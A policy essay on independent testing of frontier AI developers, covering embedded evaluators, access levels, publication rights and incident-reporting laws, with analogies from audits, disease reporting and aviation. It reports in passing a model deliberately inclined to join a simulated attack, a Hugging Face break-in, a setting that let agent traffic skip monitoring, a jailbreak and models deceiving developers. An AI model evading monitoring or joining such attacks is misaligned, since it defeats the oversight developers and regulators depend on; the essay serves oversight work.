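AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories did. New laws may not change this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. If the developer can pick the auditor and set the fee, the law will recreate the system that failed in Gujarat.

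In the newest arrangement, embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such a team, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised the same. Anthropic described its agreement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* in October. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

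The terms of outside testing differ considerably. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its contract in unusual detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its own more briefly.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six METR staff | An agreed scope for each assessor |
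| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions only | Transluce's contract covers intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto or delay | No veto over METR's reports | OpenAI may request a delay, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilot because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

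As written, Anthropic's terms are stronger, though it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. The meaning of "narrow" also matters a great deal. Amodei's proposal, as *Embedded Assessments* describes it, would let a developer remove material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A finding that would drive away customers could easily be both commercially sensitive and unfavourable, so someone other than the developer needs to settle such disputes.

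Both developers still choose their own assessor. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It decides whether to grant each request for more access, although Transluce can tell the public what OpenAI refused.

The payment arrangement looks better in Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, because Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. But an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and a harsh report could put that assessment at risk. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluators, which cover pay that depends on the result and when an evaluator should step aside. Such conditions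 help with money and personal ties, but not with an evaluator's need to be invited back.

Random assignment would help with that, but few organisations can do the work, and a new team needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A regulator could, for example, collect a fee from every large developer and randomly assign each one an evaluator for two years at a time. Developers could object to an evaluator on security grounds, as long as they had to give reasons and could not keep objecting until they got a friendlier one.

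Re-checking is the part of the Gujarat system that AI testing most lacks. OpenAI has four assessors, but they do not appear to repeat one another's work. For example, Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. A second team could repeat a random fifth of either assessor's tests on a stored copy of the same model.

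Having a second team repeat the tests would expose invented or careless results, but it might not expose a missed danger. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the pollution directly, whereas two AI teams with weak elicitation could both wrongly conclude that a model is harmless. One way to test evaluators is to give them a model with a known fault. *Embedded Assessments* describes an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it. An evaluator that missed the same fault would deserve less trust when it declared another model safe.

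### How much can an outsider see?

An independent evaluator with poor access may honestly report that it found nothing. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, partly to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access under the European Union's code of practice.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
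|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals, such as how likely the model thought each possible next word was | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

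Suppose a model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the public version may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the skill or has it and refuses to use it. An evaluator who can retrain the model can remove the refusals and measure the skill directly. A developer can also help at AL1 by supplying a version that does not refuse.

Giving evaluators more access brings more risk for the developer. An evaluator can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and someone who steals a version that doesn't refuse requests could use it for crime. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as secure rooms and temporary accounts. The time evaluators get also matters. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude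 Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluators get more than 20 working days.

Even AL3 covers only the model, while some dangers depend on how a developer uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but METR's first visit to Anthropic in March 2026 supports it. The METR researcher found that changing a single setting could make an AI agent's traffic look as if it came from somewhere else, so that Anthropic's monitoring skipped it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The researcher also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within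 24 hours.

Outside investigators may not get full access even when they work inside the company. When METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### What the public gets to read

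*Embedded Assessments* describes four ways to handle publication.

| Option | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | The public cannot press the developer to fix anything |
| Bare notice | Who reviewed which developer, when and why | Readers may assume that the developer passed |
| Summary report | The main findings, limits and recommendations | Readers cannot check the evidence |
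| Detailed report | The methods, evidence and open questions as well | It takes more work and could expose secrets |

With either type of report, the contract may include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings but not the notice that a review took place. This is weaker than a right to publish, but readers might still learn something from the notice. In Dye's model, a company with a bad result can stay silent because outsiders do not know whether it has tested. After a public notice, they know that it has. If most developers publish their assessors' findings and one uses its exit clause, readers can reasonably suspect that its result was bad. But if contracts routinely keep all findings secret, readers learn nothing about the result from the notice alone.

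Recent reports fall somewhere between a summary and full disclosure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information about their internal AI agents. METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the report, but the companies decided which confidential details it could include, and the report does not mark every omission. OpenAI's contract for the Hugging Face investigation let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work. OpenAI redacted little, but an evaluator that knows about such a clause may leave out details it expects the company to redact.

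An outsider can also check whether a company's redactions are reasonable. Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on whether one of its models might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses the quality of the report's argument and what Anthropic removed from the public version. The public still has to trust METR, but it doesn't have to rely on Anthropic alone to judge whether the missing passages matter.

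Stronger publication rights may make developers less willing to admit assessors. Lawyers can already obtain some confidential reviews. After a data breach at Capital One, for example, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. An AI developer that admits an assessor also creates a record that California's attorney general or the European Commission might later want. *Embedded Assessments* acknowledges that voluntary reviews can expose well-meaning developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that refuse.

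Suppose that ten developers each have one serious flaw, and that an assessor who is let in finds it 80% of the time. If assessors may publish everything, four developers let them in, and the assessors find 3.2 flaws on average. If developers can block publication, nine let assessors in, and the assessors find 7.2 flaws on average. Assume that developers repair every flaw that becomes public but only some of those they can keep secret. Even if developers block every report, letting them do so leads to more repairs as long as they fix more than about 44% of the secret flaws. But the public would learn much less about which developers to trust.

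Nobody has measured how strongly publication rights deter real developers. Anthropic gave up its veto, which suggests some developers will accept strong terms, perhaps to win the trust of customers and officials. *Embedded Assessments* recommends going further, with detailed reports at least every quarter and full editorial control for the evaluator.

A legal duty to admit assessors would remove much of the trade-off. In Gujarat, plants with the new, stricter auditors filed audits about as often as plants under the ordinary system (70% versus 74% in the first year, and 70% versus 64% in the second). Plants had little to gain by refusing, because the board could close a plant that filed nothing. But about three in ten still did not file, some because they claimed to be exempt. A duty to admit AI assessors would therefore also need clear rules about whom it covers and officials willing to enforce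 it.

### Testers with interests of their own

Independent evaluators are scarce, and rivals, customers and governments do some of the outside testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was found to be better aligned than one of Anthropic's Claude models, so the companies did not report only bad news about each other.

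The arrangement probably encouraged restraint, because each company knew that the other would also publish. Neither result was likely to get a model banned. By contrast, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached officials who could take the model off the market, and Anthropic had no such power over Amazon. But two rivals that test each other could agree to go easy on each other. Random re-checks by a third party would make such a deal riskier.

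A customer usually wants accurate results about anything that could disrupt its own business. It may have the skill to test a model thoroughly and, if it buys enough, the power to demand fixes. But it has little reason to look for dangers to other people or to publish what it finds. If it has built products around the model, it may even prefer a quiet fix to a public warning, because a ban on the model would hurt it too.

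A government laboratory doesn't need a developer's money or goodwill to survive, but its staff may have other loyalties. CAISI, for example, has a duty to defend American companies abroad. After the order on Fable 5, developers may also hesitate to show such a laboratory everything.

Testing by several countries can help, mostly if they work separately. Suppose each of two laboratories misses a particular flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 9% of the time. But if they use the same tasks and tools and have the same restricted access, they will tend to miss it together, and the chance that both do could stay close to 30%.

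Testers can also share a political bias. Close allies may both want a rival country's model to look bad, so their agreement would do little to convince officials in Beijing. A more convincing exercise would have laboratories from countries with opposing interests test the same set of models, including their own, using a method agreed in advance. Each would publish its results even if the other disagreed. This would be easiest with open-weight models, because no developer would have to grant access.

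Governments might later agree to accept one another's test results, which would spare developers from repeating evaluations in every market. They would then have to decide who picks the laboratory. European carmakers could take a new model to whichever national authority they liked, and AI developers with the same freedom would have an incentive to choose the most lenient laboratory.

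## Do people report more when reporting is not punished?

On 20 May 2003, Canada announced that a cow in Alberta had bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Other countries immediately stopped buying Canadian cattle and beef. According to *An Economic Chronology of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy in North America* (Mathews, Vandeveer and Gustafson, 2006), Canada had exported 47% of its beef production the year before, four fifths of it to the United States. In the third quarter of 2003, Canadian revenue from cattle and calves fell to $500 million, from $1.8 billion a year earlier.

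That figure comes from The Western Producer's *Canada penalized for honesty on BSE case* (2003), which also reported that the world animal health body, then called the Office International des Epizooties (OIE), had complained that many countries banned imports without consulting its trade standards or analysing the risk. The OIE warned that such bans penalise countries that look for disease and report it openly, and so may make them reluctant to report future cases. Alberta's premier, Ralph Klein, made the point more crudely when he said that any self-respecting rancher would have "shot, shovelled and shut up", according to The Western Producer's *Klein's BSE comment questioned*, though he later denied that he had been advising the farmer.

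The importers had some reason to worry. British scientists had linked BSE to a fatal human brain disease in 1996, and an infected cow can look healthy for years, so one case could mean there were others. Canada had found five cases by April 2006. But cattle do not catch BSE from each other, and some cuts of beef carry far less risk than others. The United States accepted this in August 2003, when it began to readmit boneless beef from younger Canadian cattle, though it did not readmit live cattle until July 2005.

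A later American case shows how easily a bad result can be overlooked before anyone reports it. In November 2004 a rapid test on a dead cow from Texas was positive for BSE, but a follow-up test was negative. The US Department of Agriculture confirmed the disease only in June 2005, after its inspector general had recommended a different test on the stored sample. By then about 30 countries had banned American beef over an earlier case. The department may have trusted the follow-up test, but it also had beef exports to protect.

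South Africa had a similar experience during the Covid-19 pandemic. It told the World Health Organization about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, according to *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations*. Over the next three weeks, governments issued 221 travel policies against South Africa and six of its neighbours, according to Tourism Update's *Southern Africa hit hardest by Omicron restrictions*. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, called this "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021). It pointed out that other countries had found the variant in people with no recent links to southern Africa, and that the reaction to those countries was very different.

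The bans also seem to have achieved little, at least in Britain. Oxford Martin School's *COVID-19 travel restrictions came too late to halt spread of Omicron* describes a study which found that Britain's "red list" hardly slowed the variant's arrival, because travellers were by then bringing it from countries not on the list. The researchers still thought travel restrictions could be useful in other outbreaks.

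### Do countries hide outbreaks to protect their trade?

Canada and South Africa both reported, so their losses show that reporting can hurt a country, but not that the prospect of such losses deters other countries from reporting. The same is true of the two cases in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000).

In September 1994 doctors in the Indian city of Surat saw patients with what looked like plague. Officials announced an outbreak immediately instead of waiting a week for laboratory results. They also counted cases very broadly, so the total rose to 876. Several countries stopped flights or food imports, and Italy turned away all Indian goods. Most estimates put India's losses at over $2 billion. An Indian institute later reported that none of the cases met WHO's laboratory standards, whereas the United States had 14 confirmed cases of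 plague that year.

Peru reported cholera in 1991 and lost more than $770 million in trade, although no cholera outbreak had been traced to commercially imported food in any documented case. Cash and Narasimhan expected other governments to conclude that reporting an outbreak could hurt their trade. A narrower lesson from the Indian case is that a government that expects the harshest response will want to wait for certainty before reporting, even though a warning is most useful in the first week of an outbreak.

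In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) looked for this effect in data on how quickly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. Worsnop found evidence that unwillingness to report also causes delay, in addition to the usual explanation that poor countries lack laboratories and staff. The study could include only outbreaks that eventually came to light, so it probably misses the most successful concealment.

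*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) is the most informative study because it covers both a new penalty for reporting and a new reward. It uses meningitis reports from 54 African countries to WHO. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, more than many could afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated their checks on travellers from countries known to have the disease, which gave governments a reason not to report cases. In 1996, after another large outbreak, WHO and its partners began to supply cheap vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, so a country had to report to get this help.

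Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether each country reported any meningitis cases each year, and measured how the trend changed after each event. They used measles as a comparison, because neither event should have affected measles reports.

| Change in the share of countries reporting, in percentage points a year | After the Saudi rule | After the vaccine offer |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 | +6.2 |
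| Measles | −1.6 (could be chance) | −0.4 (could be chance) |
| Meningitis compared with measles | −3.4 (weak evidence) | +6.6 |

Among 54 countries, a fall of 5 percentage points means that nearly three countries a year stopped reporting. The effect of the vaccine offer is more reliable than the fall after the Saudi rule, which looks less certain once measles is taken into account.

Most of the countries that went silent lay outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of large epidemics. Countries outside the belt had reported an average of about 300 cases each between 1966 and 1979, compared with almost 1,400 inside it. A country that had always reported few cases could report none without arousing suspicion, but nobody would have believed a country in the belt that suddenly had no meningitis. Dye's model of disclosure predicts this pattern, because in the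 model silence works only for those who might plausibly have nothing to report. The pattern also counts against the idea that the Saudi rule had simply reduced meningitis through vaccination, because cases should then have fallen inside the belt as well.

The researchers could not observe the true number of outbreaks, and they caution that this kind of study cannot prove what caused the changes. WHO also introduced a standard way of reporting meningitis at about the same time as the vaccine offer. That should have increased reporting most inside the belt, where the disease was common, but the rise was larger outside it.

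The vaccine was a good reward because only a country with a real epidemic would want it. A cash payment for each report would have attracted false alarms. AI developers might similarly respond to an offer of help that only a developer with a real problem could use, such as government engineers to contain a model that had escaped its test environment. This kind of reward also avoids much of the danger that large rewards for public warnings will spur on rivals.

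Trade is only one reason for missing reports. For *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), Talwar, Griffith and colleagues surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, mostly in lower-middle-income countries, and interviewed 16 of them.

| Factor | Share who said it had a high impact on reporting |
|---|---|
| Too few staff to report | 50% |
| Staff fear punishment or blame | 43% |
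| Fear of economic damage | 36% |
| Training in what to report and how | 71% |
| Rewarding people who report | 45% |
| Punishing people who fail to report | 20% |

The respondents were volunteers, and the survey recorded their opinions rather than what happened. Their stories are still useful because they show reports being held back well below national government. One epidemiologist had investigated cholera in a town that did not want to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourists. Another described a province that blocked a hospital's report of an unusual disease because the hospital's head would have been in trouble. Similarly, an AI developer's head of safety could be honest with regulators but not hear about a problem from a team that feared blame for delaying a launch.

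### Keeping the response in proportion

Importers cannot be expected to ignore a dangerous disease just because the exporter reported it honestly. A government can waive a fine for an honest company with little risk, but people may get hurt if it waives a ban that protects them. The animal health rules are therefore meant to limit how far a ban goes and how long it lasts.

In May 2005 the OIE classified countries' BSE risk as negligible, controlled or undetermined. A country's status depends on its precautions and monitoring as well as on whether it has had a case, so a country that finds an infected cow can keep selling most of its beef if it has good controls. The OIE's standards also listed products, such as milk and hides, that countries should accept whatever the exporter's status. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, importers should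 also take account of differences between regions, so a disease in one province need not halt trade with the whole country.

These rules depend on importers following them, and the OIE protested in 2003 because importers had ignored a valid standard. WHO's rules have the same weakness. Under its revised health regulations, which took effect in 2007, a country that significantly restricts travel or trade beyond WHO's advice must explain its scientific reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot make it do so, and the rule did not protect South Africa in 2021. Cash and Narasimhan had suggested a fund to help reporting countries recover their losses, which would not depend on importers following the rules. Rich countries would have to pay for it, but they would also benefit from earlier warnings.

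The order on Fable 5 was about as broad as the first bans on Canadian beef. A narrower order might have set a review date and required Anthropic to block the kind of request that Amazon's jailbreak had exposed, or to limit cybersecurity work to vetted customers. Narrow orders are harder to write for AI models than for beef, because officials cannot easily separate a model's dangerous uses from its harmless ones. But even a review date alone would have made the consequences of a finding more predictable.

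### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

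The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all use it.

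Suppose a pilot misreads an instrument, flies 500 feet below the assigned altitude, and reports the mistake to NASA within ten days. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove identifying details and return the part of the form with the pilot's name, which the pilot keeps as proof of having reported. If the FAA later discovers the mistake from radar records, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence.

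The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows the pilot is not competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. A pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years cannot use the waiver. Under its own regulations, the FAA cannot use the report itself as evidence in enforcement unless a crime or accident is involved, but it can use evidence from any other source.

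NASA has received well over a million reports this way, and it publishes them in a searchable database with the identifying details removed. This total does not show how much the waiver affects reporting, because nobody ran a similar system without one for comparison. Pilots also have a stronger personal interest in safety than most people who file reports, because they are on the plane. The reports can't show how common a problem is either, because people choose what to send in.

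An AI version could work well for individual engineers, who might report a near miss to an outside body with no power over them or their company. It would work less well for the developer, which cares more about its market than about any one employee's licence.

### Companies that report their own violations

The EPA has offered American companies a safe harbour since 1995, under what it calls its audit policy. A company that finds it has broken an environmental rule can avoid most of the penalty if it meets nine conditions. The most important are that the company:

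- found the violation through a regular audit or compliance system, and not through monitoring that the law already required
- told the EPA within 21 days
- did so before the EPA or anyone else was likely to have found it
- fixed the problem, usually within 60 days, and took steps to prevent another
- had not committed the same violation at the same site in the past three years

Violations that cause serious actual harm do not qualify. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so cheating and then confessing should not be profitable.

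Suppose a factory saved $5,000 by neglecting its paperwork on toxic chemicals, and the EPA would normally add a $40,000 penalty for the seriousness of the violation. If the factory meets all nine conditions, it pays only the $5,000. If it found the problem by chance but meets the other eight, the EPA cuts the $40,000 by three quarters, and the factory pays $15,000 in all. The difference gives companies a reason to look for violations as well as report them, which is unusual in a safe harbour and would suit AI well.

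Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the policy in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) and found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and also if the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. This is fairly direct evidence that people report more when reporting is not punished, and equally good evidence that they report more when somebody may catch them. In terms of the earlier condition for testing, immunity makes disclosure less harmful to the facility, while inspections make staying silent riskier.

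In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short asked whether the companies deserved their lenient treatment. Regulators inspected facilities less once those facilities had reported themselves, which would be a mistake if the reports were only for show. But the facilities later complied better with the rules and improved their environmental performance, compared with facilities that had not reported. Toffel and Short could not fully rule out that a manager who had already decided to clean up a plant would both report and improve regardless of the policy.

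Some companies that promised to police themselves did not do so. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that companies with poor records were less likely to keep this promise, and that close regulatory surveillance made companies more likely to keep it. A regulator that treated every self-reported violation as proof of good character would therefore sometimes be wrong.

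### What can go wrong with a safe harbour

A safe harbour can let a company off too lightly. The FAA runs a separate programme in which airlines, rather than pilots, can avoid fines by reporting and correcting their own violations. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed required checks for cracks in the bodies of 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor on good terms with the airline let it keep flying them for several more days while it carried out the checks. Several of the aircraft had cracks. FAA inspectors complained to Congress, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

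The written rules were adequate in that case, because they required the airline to stop the violation as soon as it found it. Oversight failed because one official could decide alone that the airline had complied. Protection from punishment should exclude serious harm and continuing violations, and someone other than the company's usual regulator should check at least some of the decisions. An AI developer that reported a dangerous bypass but kept selling the model without fixing the bypass should lose the protection.

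Companies may also use a safe harbour mainly to clear up trivial matters. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported under the EPA's policy tended to be minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and were often failures to file paperwork. A company might even report small problems to look honest while hiding a large one. Minor reports are still useful, because several small incidents can reveal a pattern, and NASA's system depends on them. Regulators should therefore make them easy to process, as the EPA now does for many simple disclosures through an online system. Regulators could also give more credit for reports of serious problems they were unlikely to discover, and none for problems that were about to come out anyway.

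The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. NASA can protect pilots by removing their names because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so readers could often guess which company a report described. If the regulator removed enough detail to prevent this, the report might be useless to customers and researchers.

A time limit on confidentiality would help, as it does for software flaws. The regulator could keep a report confidential while the developer repairs the problem, then publish a summary unless that would help attackers. People harmed by an incident should hear about it directly and much sooner. They should also keep the right to sue, because a regulator's promise not to fine a developer shouldn't deprive victims of compensation. The risk of being sued would still give the developer some reason to stay silent,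 but it would also give it a reason to prevent harm.

### What AI developers must now report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's, is law but does not apply until 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them.

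| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious safety incidents, broadly as in California | Incidents that cause serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights; the code adds serious security breaches |
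| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | State officials, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from public records requests | State records law protects trade secrets, among other things | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
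| False statements | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to formal requests |
| Protection for staff | Specific rules for staff who work on serious risks | General state whistleblower law | The EU's whistleblower directive |

All three deal mainly with incidents, so most of the findings in this report fall outside the duty to notify. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 injured nobody and probably would not have counted as an incident under any of them. OpenAI arguably did not have to report even the Hugging Face break-in. California's rule on deceptive models comes closest to covering an early warning, because it does not require an injury. But the rule excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and applies only where the behaviour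 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

As with Europe's rule on software flaws, leaving out test results avoids discouraging the search for dangers, but regulators must learn about most findings in other ways. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks from models they use internally. Developers that follow the European code send the AI Office a report on each model before they release it.

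These duties leave a lot of room for weak testing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the AI Act and SB 53 both call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods open. The European code asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them. A developer that ran a light test and described it accurately would not have made a false statement. California also exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and with reasonable grounds. The exemption is sensible because developers would otherwise say as little as possible. However, it makes the penalty hard to apply to anything except a clear lie.

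Staff may be the best check on developers that deliberately avoid testing. In California, employees who assess or manage serious risks can tell the attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a catastrophic danger or that it has broken the Act. The developer may not retaliate, and large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. If a company's published framework promises a test and managers quietly drop it, the employees who would have run the test can report that. The law therefore covers some cases of deliberate non-testing, which a duty to report results cannot do, but only if the framework promised the test. An engineer in another department who notices that the test was dropped has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

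### Could a report still lead to a ban?

None of the three laws stops a government from using a developer's report as grounds for an export control or a procurement ban. California's comes closest to encouraging this, because its attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the federal government. They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the law does not limit what federal officials do with the reports. Neither California nor New York could set such a limit, because a state cannot forbid the Commerce Department to use its own powers.

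In Europe, the AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the rules, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. American pilots distrusted the same arrangement in 1975. It lets the office act quickly on dangers it learns about, but a developer that reports an incident is also giving evidence to the body that may fine it.

A US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, offers a better model. It requires companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious cyberattacks to the cybersecurity agency CISA. Governments generally may not use information obtained solely from such a report to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, but they can still act on what they learn elsewhere.

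A similar rule for AI would not have helped Anthropic in June, because officials heard about the jailbreak from Amazon. It might also be too strong for a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since no responsible government would promise to ignore that. A workable version could let officials use a developer's own report to restrict a model only as far as they need to contain the danger. They would have to give written reasons and set a date by which they must lift the restriction or justify it again. They would need other evidence to impose a fine or a permanent exclusion. Congress would have to write the rule, because a promise from one Commerce Secretary would not bind the next. The rule would protect developers only in the United States, and they could still lose the European or Chinese market if a report reached Brussels or Beijing.
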